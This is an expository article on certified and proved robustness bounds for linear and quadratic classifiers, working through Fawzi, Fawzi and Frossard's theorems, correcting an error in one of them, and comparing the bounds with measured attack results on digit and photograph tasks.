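# Certified robustness bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers, and what such bounds do and do not guarantee for deep networks

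## What does it mean to put a bound on a classifier's robustness?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or a number from 0 to 9 for a scanned digit. Its adversarial robustness is how far someone trying to change the assigned class has to alter the input. For many image classifiers, a change too faint for a person to notice is enough. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input an adversarial example. A robustness bound is a proved statement that no adversarial perturbation exists below a certain size, or that one must exist below a certain size.

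How much can be proved depends heavily on the kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. A quadratic classifier works with products of pairs of features. Both are simple enough that proofs are short and distances can be computed exactly. Most of this exactness is lost for deep networks, which are mostly what people use on images and which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each.

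Two groups found the problem independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, studied it in computer security. They trained malware detectors on PDF files, described each file by how often about 100 keywords occurred in it, and then edited malicious files step by step in whatever direction lowered the detector's score fastest. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image networks and named the altered images adversarial examples. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could produce a near-identical image that the network misclassified. In one batch of photographs, all the altered versions were classified as "ostrich".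 Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause was the networks' linear nature, which is one reason to study linear classifiers closely.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a digit is a list of 784 numbers, or a point $x$ in 784-dimensional space. A two-class classifier computes a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score decides the class. With more classes, the classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, which for two classes is where $f(x) = 0$.

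The robust radius of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. For example, suppose each input has two features, x and y, and its score is 10 − x − y. The decision boundary is the line x + y = 10, where the score is zero. The point (3, 3) has a score of 4, and the nearest point on the boundary is (5, 5), so the robust radius of (3, 3) is √8, or about 2.83. Every point inside a circle of that radius around (3, 3) has the same class as (3, 3). The same definition applies to curved boundaries, which most real classifiers have, but the nearest boundary point is much harder to find.

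The circle measures distance by the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in each feature, add, take the root. The other common choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. Under $\ell_\infty$ the growing circle becomes a growing square, whose corner meets the line at the same point (5, 5) when the square reaches 2 units out from the dot. So the same dot has a robust radius of 2.83 in one norm and 2 in the other, and a radius quoted without its norm means very little. In high dimensions the gap can be large. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2.8 in $\ell_2$. In general, with $d$ features,

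$$\|r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_\infty .$$

A threat model is the stated set of perturbations that an adversary may use. This set is usually every change of norm at most some number ε, but it can be defined in other ways. Biggio and colleagues, for example, allowed their attacker to add keywords to a PDF but not to remove any, since deleting an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. For images, the ideal set would contain every change after which a person would still give the picture its old label, but nobody has a formula for that set. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) discusses the effects of using a norm instead. Fawzi and colleagues think $\ell_\infty$ is probably the better choice for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white. But they also draw a set of pale sports balls in which every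 pixel differs by less than 0.11 between a basketball and a football, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.11 would let the attacker change one into the other. They conclude that the right norm depends on the application, which seems correct.

### Risk and robustness come apart

Fawzi and colleagues write the robust radius of a two-class classifier as

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}(x;f) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)\,f(x+r) \le 0,$$

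where the condition is a compact way of requiring that the score changes sign or reaches zero. Average robustness, $\rho_{\text{adv}}(f)$, is the mean of this radius over the distribution from which the inputs come. Risk, $R(f)$, is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from that distribution.

$\rho_{\text{adv}}$ does not depend on the true labels, so a misclassified input's distance to the boundary counts towards the average like any other. Szegedy and colleagues instead measured the smallest perturbation that leads to a wrong answer, which is zero for an input already misclassified. $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is therefore never smaller than their earlier measure, and an upper bound on it holds for both. Because $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is an average, it can be large even when many inputs lie close to the boundary. If half the inputs lie 0.01 from the boundary and half lie 2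 away, the average is about 1, yet a perturbation of size about 0.01 is enough to change the classifier's output on half the inputs.

Low risk and high robustness do not imply each other. A constant classifier, which puts every input in the same class, is perfectly robust because no perturbation changes its decision, but it is useless. A classifier can also make no errors while its boundary passes very close to every input; Fawzi and colleagues construct a linear example. The constant classifier is also linear, with all its weights set to zero, so a theorem stating that no linear classifier is robust would be false. A true theorem limiting the robustness of linear classifiers must therefore take accuracy into account, which is why the bounds proved in 2015 include risk.

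*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the probability that an input is classified correctly and that no perturbation of size up to ε changes its class. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. The constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% on two equally common classes for every ε, because no perturbation changes its output but it is correct only half the time.

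### Limits, certificates and attacks

People use the word "bound" for three quite different claims, and two of them point in the same direction, which doesn't help.

A robustness limit is a proved upper bound on average robustness that holds for every classifier in a family, however it is trained. The results of Fawzi and colleagues are limits. They imply, for example, that an error-free linear classifier on two equally common classes cannot have an average robustness above half the distance between the class means. Fawzi and colleagues say such results "certify the instability" of a class of classifiers. Calling classifiers unstable requires a threshold, a perturbation size small enough that a person would not change the label. They set it at a tenth of the average distance between a training point and the nearest training point of the opposite class, which is a judgement, not a proved result.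 If the limit is below the threshold, every sufficiently accurate classifier in the family has inputs that a perturbation smaller than the threshold will flip. The limit doesn't identify those inputs, and others may be safe. A large limit doesn't show that any particular classifier is robust, because no classifier has to reach it.

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the robust radius of a given classifier at a given input. *CNN-Cert* (2018), which deals with image networks, describes it as a ball around the input within which no perturbation can change the decision. This is what "certified robustness" now usually means. Readers who expect this meaning will be confused by the 2015 paper, which certifies the fragility of a whole family of classifiers rather than the stability of one classifier at one input. If the classifier mislabels the input, a certificate guarantees that it gives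 the same wrong label throughout the ball.

The simplest certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. On the squared paper, the score 10 minus the two coordinates changes by at most √2 for each unit of Euclidean distance. At (3, 3) the score is 4, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of 4/√2, or 2.83. Here the certificate equals the robust radius exactly. Had someone managed to prove only that the constant is no larger than 2, the certificate would have been 4/2 = 2, which is true but falls short. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the argument as a cone with its tip at the input's score: the score can fall no faster than the sides of the cone, so the boundary can be no nearer than the place where the cone reaches zero. With several classes the same reasoning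 applies to the gap between the winning score and each rival,

$$\|r\|_p \le \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L^j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the class of } x + r \text{ is still } c,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $L^j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap to class $j$, measured in the matching norm.

A small certificate may mean that the classifier is fragile, or only that the proof was crude. Szegedy and colleagues warned that although a small bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out nearby adversarial examples, a large bound does not show that any exist.

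An attack searches for an adversarial perturbation. If it finds one, the robust radius can be no larger than the size of that perturbation. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and moves straight to the right hits the line after 4 units, at (7, 3), which shows that the radius is at most 4. Weng and colleagues remark that any attack method can easily produce such upper bounds, while lower bounds are hard to find. Fawzi and colleagues caution that their own measurements are also upper bounds, because their search is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Their paper therefore contains both proven limits and measured attack results, and it matters which kind is being quoted.

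A failed attack gives no bound on a classifier's robustness. Biggio and colleagues found in early work that a basic search made neural networks look much more robust than a linear detector, because the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions and the search had no slope to follow for many files. When they added a term that pushed malicious files to resemble legitimate ones, many more files evaded the same networks.

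For one classifier at one input, then, the true distance sits between two numbers:

$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; \text{robust radius} \;\le\; \text{size of any successful perturbation}.$$

With the cruder Lipschitz constant, the squared-paper example gives 2 ≤ 2.83 ≤ 4. On real networks the interval can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares its two ends on ten handwritten digits. Both for networks with ordinary training and for those whose training included attacked images, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation the attack could find. The robust radius lies between the two, but we can't tell from these two numbers alone whether the certified bound was too loose or the attack too weak.

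Certificates and attacks can also bound robust accuracy on a whole test set. Suppose that a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, that 50 of those 90 have a certificate at radius ε, and that an attack within ε succeeds on 20 of the other 40. The certified accuracy is 50%, and the empirical robust accuracy (the share of images labeled correctly and unbroken by the attacks tried) is 70%. The robust accuracy on the 100 images is at least 50% and at most 70%, because 20 correctly labeled images have neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

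### Being robust and being certifiable

Brau and colleagues also distinguish between a classifier that is robust and one whose robustness we can prove by computation. They regard the two properties as logically independent. A linear classifier is trivially certifiable because the distance from an input to its boundary has a closed formula, but if the boundary runs close to the data, all its certificates are tiny. Conversely, a network trained with heavy image distortions may be hard to fool even if we have no way to prove it.

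The first example, a linear classifier that is certifiable but fragile, holds without qualification. The second, a large network that is robust but not certifiable, needs a slightly loose reading. By their formal definition, a classifier is certifiable if some program returns a nonzero radius for each input, and they point out that an exhaustive verifier could in principle do this by repeatedly halving the range of candidate radii. But exhaustive verification is NP-complete for the most common type of deep network, which in practice rules it out for large ones. If "not certifiable" is read as "not certifiable with a practical amount of computation", robustness and certifiability are independent where it matters, in the choice between actual models. However, anyone can check that a linear classifier is certifiable and fragile, whereas the evidence that a large network is robust but uncertifiable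 consists mostly of failed attacks.

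## How robust can an accurate linear or quadratic classifier be at best?

Fawzi and colleagues derive their limits by applying one general inequality between robustness and risk to linear and quadratic classifiers. A classifier that is usually right has a positive average score on one class and a negative average score on the other. In some tasks, no function in the family being considered can make those two averages differ by much, so an accurate classifier's scores are mostly close to zero. If a score close to zero means that the boundary is near, most inputs lie near the boundary and the classifier is fragile.

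There are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, which make up shares $p_1$ and $p_{-1}$ of all inputs. $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_{-1}$ are averages over each class. The true label $y(x)$ depends only on the input $x$, and every input has Euclidean length at most $M$.

### From a small score to a nearby boundary

Fawzi and colleagues call their condition on the classifier assumption (A). It requires two constants, $\tau > 0$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, such that every input of length at most $M$ satisfies

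$$\text{dist}(x, S_-) \le \tau \max(0, f(x))^{\gamma}, \qquad \text{dist}(x, S_+) \le \tau \max(0, -f(x))^{\gamma}.$$

Here $S_+$ is the set of points with a score of zero or more, and $S_-$ is the set with a score of zero or less. An input with a positive score must reach $S_-$ to change class, so the two lines together give $\Delta_{\text{adv}}(x;f) \le \tau |f(x)|^{\gamma}$.

Assumption (A) limits how slowly the score can fall, so the boundary can be no farther than a certain distance, as a limit on robustness requires. Certificates instead require a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the score can fall.

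The exponent $\gamma$ allows for scores that flatten out near the boundary. For example, a classifier with one feature $x$ and the score $x^3$ gives the input 0.1 a score of only 0.001, although the boundary is 0.1 away. The distance is the cube root of the score, so (A) holds with $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\tau = 1$. If $\gamma = 1$, the distance is at most proportional to the score.

Many functions satisfy (A). Łojasiewicz proved in 1961 that inequalities of this form hold on bounded sets for analytic functions (those that equal a power series near every point), and later work covers piecewise linear functions with $\gamma = 1$. But these theorems tend to prove that $\tau$ exists without giving its value, and the limit can't be calculated without it. Both constants are explicit for linear and quadratic classifiers, which is why the 2015 results cover only those two classes.

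### The general inequality

Lemma 4.1 states that any classifier satisfying (A) has

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le 4^{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\Big(p_1\mathbb{E}_1[f(x)] - p_{-1}\mathbb{E}_{-1}[f(x)] + 2\|f\|_\infty R(f)\Big)^{\gamma},$$

where $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute score that any point of length at most $M$ can have.

The proof divides the inputs into four groups, by true class and by the sign of the score. In each group, (A) lets us replace the robust radius by $\tau|f(x)|^\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ is at most 1, $t^\gamma$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at most the power of the average. That leaves a sum of four terms, each raised to the power $\gamma$. This sum is at most $4^{1-\gamma}$ times the total of the four terms raised to the power $\gamma$, with equality when the four terms are the same size. The total is $\mathbb{E}|f(x)|$, the average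 absolute score.

The last step is where risk comes in. On a correctly labelled input, $|f(x)|$ equals $y(x)f(x)$. On a mislabelled input $y(x)f(x)$ is negative, and one has to add $2|f(x)|$ to get back to the absolute value. Averaging over everything gives

$$\mathbb{E}|f(x)| = p_1\mathbb{E}_1[f(x)] - p_{-1}\mathbb{E}_{-1}[f(x)] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|f(x)|\,\mathbf{1}(f \text{ is wrong at } x)\big],$$

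where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The final term is at most $2\|f\|_\infty R(f)$, which completes the proof.

The factor $4^{1-\gamma}$ turns out to be unnecessary, though the paper doesn't remark on it. It enters only because the proof handles the four groups separately. Applying Jensen's inequality once, to all inputs together, gives

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[|f(x)|^\gamma\big] \le \tau\,\big(\mathbb{E}|f(x)|\big)^\gamma,$$

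and the risk step then goes through as before. For linear classifiers this makes no difference, since $\gamma = 1$ and the factor is 1 anyway. For quadratic classifiers the factor is 2, so the published bound is twice as large as it needs to be.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has the score $f(x) = w^Tx + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the intercept. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^Tx+b|/\|w\|_2$, so (A) holds with equality for $\tau = 1/\|w\|_2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Fawzi and colleagues leave out classifiers with $|b| > M\|w\|_2$ because these give every input the same label.

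Three quantities in the general inequality still depend on the weights:

- The weights contribute $w^T(p_1\mathbb{E}_1[x] - p_{-1}\mathbb{E}_{-1}[x])$ to the difference in average scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\|w\|_2$ times the length of the vector in brackets.
- The intercept contributes $b(p_1 - p_{-1})$, which is at most $M\|w\|_2|p_1 - p_{-1}|$.
- The largest absolute score is at most $2M\|w\|_2$.

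Each of these contains $\|w\|_2$, which cancels against $\tau$. The result is Theorem 5.2:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \big\|p_1\mathbb{E}_1[x] - p_{-1}\mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\big\|_2 + M\big(|p_1 - p_{-1}| + 4R(f)\big).$$

If the classes are equally common and the intercept is zero, the largest score is at most $M\|w\|_2$, and the bound tightens to

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}_1[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\big\|_2 + 2MR(f).$$

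The distinguishability of a task for linear classifiers is the distance between the class means. It depends only on the data, so no training method can increase it. Fawzi and colleagues expect it to be small for most image tasks, because objects in a class vary so much in position and shape that the average images of different classes look much alike.

The bound is most useful when the classes are about equally common. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, the term $M|p_1 - p_{-1}|$ adds $0.8M$ to the limit even if the classifier makes no errors.

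For equally common classes one can also write down the average robustness exactly, because nothing was lost before the three inequalities in the list. The paper doesn't give this formula, but it follows in one line from the proof:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) = \tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}_1[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\big\|_2\cos\theta + 2R(f)\,\delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the two class means, and $\delta$ is the average distance from the mislabelled inputs to the boundary. The theorem replaces $\cos\theta$ by 1 and $\delta$ by $2M$, so an error-free linear classifier reaches the limit only if its weights point straight from one class mean to the other. For example, suppose the class means are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the inputs vary only in their first coordinate. A vertical boundary through the origin is 1 unit from the inputs on average. Turning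 the boundary by 60 degrees changes no labels but halves the average distance.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) studies this angle. It measures the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. It also shows that a boundary can tilt a lot while few labels change. If the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the narrow direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. When the means don't differ in that direction, this tilt reduces the distance from the means to the boundary by a factor of about six. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor way to detect a tilted boundary.

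Tanay and Griffin also give an example of a task that allows a linear classifier to be robust. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The class means differ by 1 in each of 5,000 pixels, so they are $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71, apart, and the limit for an error-free linear classifier is about 35. The linear classifier they trained had almost all its weight spread evenly over the right half, which is the best possible direction for the weights. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, at which point a person would be unsure too. So linearity alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. The theorem rules out a linear classifier that is both robust and accurate when the class means are close together.

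### Quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues consider quadratic classifiers of the form $f(x) = x^TAx$, where the symmetric matrix $A$ holds the weights. The score $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of products of pairs of features, with no linear or constant term. Fawzi and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of $A$, $\lambda_{\min}$, to be negative and the largest, $\lambda_{\max}$, to be positive, since otherwise the score never changes sign. They also assume that neither eigenvalue is more than $K$ times the other in absolute value.

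Rotating the coordinates so that $A$ becomes diagonal turns the score into a weighted sum of squares, whose most negative weight is $-\nu$, where $\nu = |\lambda_{\min}|$. If an input $x$ has a positive score, moving it away from zero along the coordinate with that weight by $\sqrt{f(x)/\nu}$ lowers the score by at least $f(x)$, to zero or below. The boundary is therefore at most $\sqrt{f(x)/\nu}$ away. The same argument works for negative scores with $\lambda_{\max}$, so (A) holds with $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\tau = \max(|\lambda_{\min}|^{-1/2}, |\lambda_{\max}|^{-1/2})$.

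The difference in average scores now depends on products of features instead of on the features themselves. Let $C_1$ be the second-moment matrix of class 1, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $x_ix_j$ over the class, and let $C_{-1}$ be the same for the other class. The difference in average scores is the sum of the entries of $A$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $p_1C_1 - p_{-1}C_{-1}$. Hölder's inequality for matrices caps this at $\|A\|\,\|p_1C_1 - p_{-1}C_{-1}\|_*$. In that product $\|A\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Since $\tau\sqrt{\|A\|}$ is at most $\sqrt K$, the general inequality becomes

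$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) \le 2\sqrt{K\,\|p_1C_1 - p_{-1}C_{-1}\|_* + 2M^2K\,R(f)}.$$

This is Theorem 6.2, corrected to have $M^2$ where the paper has $M$. The paper's proof bounds $|x^TAx|$ by $\|A\|\,\|x\|$, and so by $\|A\|M$. But $x$ appears twice in $x^TAx$, so the right bound is $\|A\|\,\|x\|^2$, which is at most $\|A\|M^2$. The 2018 journal version by Fawzi and colleagues repeats the error. *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, a short workshop paper by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), gives the theorem without proof and with the same $M$.

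The printed bound can't be right in general, because it scales incorrectly with the data. If every input is multiplied by 100, every robust radius grows a hundredfold, while the risk and $K$ stay the same. If the two classes have equal second-moment matrices, only the risk term remains under the root, and the printed bound grows only tenfold. As the scale increases, the robustness eventually exceeds the bound. With $M^2$ in place of $M$, the two grow at the same rate. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because the experiments use images of length 1, for which $M = M^2$, and the worked example uses an error-free classifier, for which the risk term is zero.

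The distinguishability for quadratic classifiers is the distance between the two classes' second-moment matrices. These matrices can differ a lot even when the classes have the same mean, for example if two features tend to rise together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other. On such a task, an error-free linear classifier must be fragile, but the bound doesn't rule out a robust, error-free quadratic one. In the journal version, Fawzi and colleagues added that they have not shown every linear classifier to be less robust than every quadratic one, only that the upper limit on robustness is usually much lower for linear classifiers.

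The bound also depends on the constant $K$. If the positive eigenvalues reach 1 and the negative ones only −0.01, then $K$ is 100 and the bound is ten times larger than for a balanced matrix. This makes sense because such a classifier puts nearly every input in one class.

### Telling vertical lines from horizontal ones

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate both theorems on a made-up task that can be worked out by hand. The inputs are square images with $d$ pixels, each containing one line on a plain background. The line is vertical in class 1 and horizontal in class −1. Background pixels are 0 and line pixels are 1, except that a small number $a$ is added to every pixel in class 1 and subtracted from every pixel in class −1. A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but they can also be told apart by brightness, because the vertical images are very slightly brighter.

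The linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i - 1$ uses only the total brightness. Its score is $\sqrt d\,a$ on every vertical image and $-\sqrt d\,a$ on every horizontal one, so it makes no errors. Its weight vector has length 1, so the absolute value of each score is the distance from the boundary, and the average robustness is $\sqrt d\,a$. The class means differ by $2a$ in every pixel, so they are $2\sqrt d\,a$ apart, and the limit for an error-free linear classifier is half that distance, $\sqrt d\,a$. This classifier reaches the limit, so no error-free linear classifier does better on this task. As $a$ shrinks, the robustness of the best one goes to zero. At $a = 0$ the class means coincide, and no linear classifier separates the classes.

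The linear bound is looser when the risk is above zero. Fawzi and colleagues took $d = 25$ and $a = 0.02$, which gives ten images, and found the highest robustness possible at each level of risk by checking every way a linear classifier can divide them. They describe their bound as reasonably close to this exact curve, but it climbs fast, from 0.1 at zero risk to about 1 when one of the ten images is mislabelled.

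For a quadratic classifier, take $d = 4$, so that each image is two pixels by two, and number the pixels down the left column ($x_1$, $x_2$) and then down the right ($x_3$, $x_4$). The classifier is

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3).$$

The factored form, which is not in the paper, makes the classifier's behaviour easy to see. Each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels. Adding the same amount to all four pixels changes neither bracket, so overall brightness has no effect. On a vertical line the brackets are both 1 or both −1, so the score is 1. On a horizontal line one bracket is 1 and the other is −1, so the score is −1. The boundary consists of the points where either bracket is zero. The smallest perturbation that reaches it moves two opposite pixels towards each other by ½ each and has size $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. This is the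 robust radius of all four images, whatever $a$ is. If $a$ is 0.05, the best linear classifier has a robustness of 0.1, so $f_{\text{quad}}$ is about seven times as robust with the same perfect accuracy.

On this task, the nuclear norm of $C_1 - C_{-1}$ is $2 + 8a$ and $K$ is 1, so the quadratic bound on the robustness of an error-free classifier is $2\sqrt{1+4a}$. For small $a$ that is about 2, nearly three times the robustness of $f_{\text{quad}}$. Fawzi and colleagues take the large nuclear norm as a sign that a robust quadratic classifier may exist, and $f_{\text{quad}}$ is one. But no error-free classifier of any kind could come near 2 on this task. An error-free classifier puts a vertical image and a horizontal one in different classes, so the straight line between them crosses the boundary somewhere, and their robust radii add up to no more than the distance between them. For $a =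 0.05$, each vertical image is about 1.43 from each horizontal one. If we pair each vertical image with a horizontal one, it follows that the average robustness of an error-free classifier is at most half that distance, or 0.714. The robustness of $f_{\text{quad}}$ is 0.707, which is practically optimal.

With $a = 0.05$, the bound is 2.19, and three things account for its looseness. The unnecessary $4^{1-\gamma}$ contributes a factor of 2. Assumption (A) contributes a factor of $\sqrt2$, because its proof moves the input along a single rotated coordinate when a diagonal path is shorter. The remaining roughly 10% arises because the nuclear norm includes the difference in brightness, which $f_{\text{quad}}$ ignores.

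### Measurements on digits and photographs

To see how real classifiers compare, Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The basic version has a flat boundary. A polynomial kernel lets the score include products of two or three features. A radial kernel lets the boundary bend around groups of training points, and a smaller width allows sharper bends.

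One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, using 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. The researchers shifted each of these images at random by up to 3 pixels in each direction. The other task was to tell airplanes from automobiles in small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, with 1,000 images each for training and testing. The researchers rescaled every image in both tasks to length 1.

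They then searched for a small perturbation of each training image that flipped the decision. The search minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for leaving the class unchanged, with the weight on size raised as far as possible while the class still flips. Any attack can miss the smallest such perturbation, so the averages below are upper bounds on the true robustness.

| Classifier | Digits: training / test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: training / test error | Photographs: robustness |
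|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.8% / 7.0% | 0.08 | 14.5% / 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0% / 1% | 0.19 | 4.2% / 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0% / 0.6% | 0.24 | 4% / 15% | 0.04 |
| Radial, width 1 | 0% / 1.1% | 0.16 | 7.6% / 16% | 0.04 |
| Radial, width 0.1 | 0% / 0.5% | 0.32 | 0% / 13.1% | 0.06 |

They compare robustness with κ, the average distance to the nearest training image of the other class, which is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the linear classifier is both the least accurate and the least robust, and the best radial classifier has a robustness of almost half of κ. On the photographs, every classifier is fragile, and the degree-2 polynomial has slightly lower measured robustness than the linear classifier, though it makes far fewer errors.

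Fawzi and colleagues say that the linear classifier's fragility on the digits is not surprising given their theorem. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the theorem implies the fragility. We can use their figures to check how much the theorems imply.

### How tight are the bounds on real data?

The paper reports the distinguishability terms for both tasks but does not add in the risk. The measured robustness is an average over the training images, so the matching risk is the training error. All images have length 1, so $M$ is 1, and the classes are about equally common. For the linear classifier on the digits, the distance-of-means term is 0.14 and the risk term is 4 × 0.048, or 0.19, so the limit is 0.33. The measured robustness is 0.08. On the photographs, the limit is 0.06 + 4 × 0.145 = 0.64, and the measured robustness is 0.04. For classifiers without an intercept,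 the limits would be 0.24 on the digits and 0.35 on the photographs.

The linear bound is about four times the measured value on the digits and sixteen times on the photographs. A limit of 0.64 is close to useless for the photographs, since a typical one is only 0.39 from a photograph of the other class. Most of both limits comes from the risk term, so the theorem restricts linear classifiers less on harder tasks, where they make more errors. This is unfortunate, because hard tasks are where one would like to prove fragility.

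The limits also don't meet the paper's own test for calling a family of classifiers unstable, which requires a limit below a tenth of κ, or 0.072 for the digits and 0.039 for the photographs. The distance-of-means terms are 0.14 and 0.06 before any risk is added, so the theorem wouldn't certify instability on either task even for a linear classifier that made no errors. The measured values, 0.08 and 0.04, are close to the thresholds. It seems reasonable to call these classifiers fragile based on the attack, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

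The exact formula for linear classifiers shows that the theorem's limit is too high because it treats every mislabelled input as if it lay a distance of $2M$ from the boundary, when mislabelled inputs usually lie close to it. If the mislabelled digits are about as far from the boundary as the average digit, 0.08, then errors contribute 2 × 0.048 × 0.08, which is less than 0.01, instead of the 0.19 that the theorem allows. This change alone lowers the limit for the digits from 0.33 to about 0.15, and the same assumption lowers the limit for the photographs from 0.64 to about 0.07.

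The remaining gap is roughly a factor of two in each case, and the tilt of the boundary accounts for it. Errors can only add to the average robustness, so for the digits the cosine of the angle between the weights and the line joining the class means is at most 0.08/0.14, which makes the angle at least 55 degrees. The same calculation gives about 50 degrees for the photographs, but this is very approximate because the figures are rounded to one digit.

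Angles of this size are normal for trained classifiers. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s and varied the regularisation, which keeps the weights small during training at the expense of some training errors. The angle between the weights and the line between the means ranged from 4 degrees with very strong regularisation to 83 degrees with very weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at a setting in between, so the most robust direction was not the most accurate one, and some of the shortfall from the limit comes from getting more digits right. Weakening the regularisation past that setting tilted the weights further and made the classifier both less robust and less accurate on new images. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to overfitting, in which the boundary tilts along directions where the data barely vary to fit the last few training images.

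The quadratic bound is weaker. Fawzi and colleagues compute its distinguishability term with $K = 1$, the smallest possible value, and get 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. Both exceed κ, which is 0.72 and 0.39. But κ limits every classifier that makes no training errors, quadratic or not. Replacing an image with its nearest neighbour from the other class changes such a classifier's decision, so its average robustness on the training set cannot exceed κ. For error-free classifiers, the published quadratic bound therefore adds no information beyond the distances between images. Two images of length 1 without negative pixels are at most 1.41 apart, so a limit of 1.4 on the digits excludes almost nothing.

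Dropping the unnecessary factor of 2 helps somewhat by lowering the terms to 0.7 on the digits, roughly equal to κ, and about 0.44 on the photographs, still above κ. The measured values for the degree-2 classifiers were 0.19 and 0.03.

Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic limit on the photographs is far above what their degree-2 classifier achieved, and they infer that a better training method could probably close some of the gap. Better training may help, but much of the gap exists because the limit is loose. On those photographs, κ implies that any classifier without training errors would reach less than half the published limit of 0.87. The theorem does not determine how robust the best accurate quadratic classifier would be.

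Comparing images across classes can also give a limit on robust accuracy that holds for any classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives this limit for an adversary who can perturb each input by up to ε. If two inputs from opposite classes are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, and whatever label a classifier gives that point is wrong for one of them. If the classes are equally common and 40% of each can be paired in this way, every classifier is wrong on at least half of the paired inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 80%. The paper proves that pairing as much of the two classes as possible gives the exact limit, which some classifier attains, although that classifier may be far more complicated than a linear or quadratic one.

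They also show that if both classes have normal distributions with the same spread and differ only in their means, no classifier has higher robust accuracy than the best linear one. But the best weights depend on ε, so the linear classifier that is most accurate on clean data is generally not the most accurate under attack.

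## Why does random noise do so much less harm than an adversarial perturbation?

Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits, each of length 1. An adversarial perturbation with an average length of 0.08 is enough to change the predicted class, while random noise must be about 0.97 long to change it even 1% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in deep networks. For linear classifiers, the gap arises because only the component of a perturbation toward the boundary matters, and in high dimensions that component is a very small part of random noise.

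### Where the factor √d comes from

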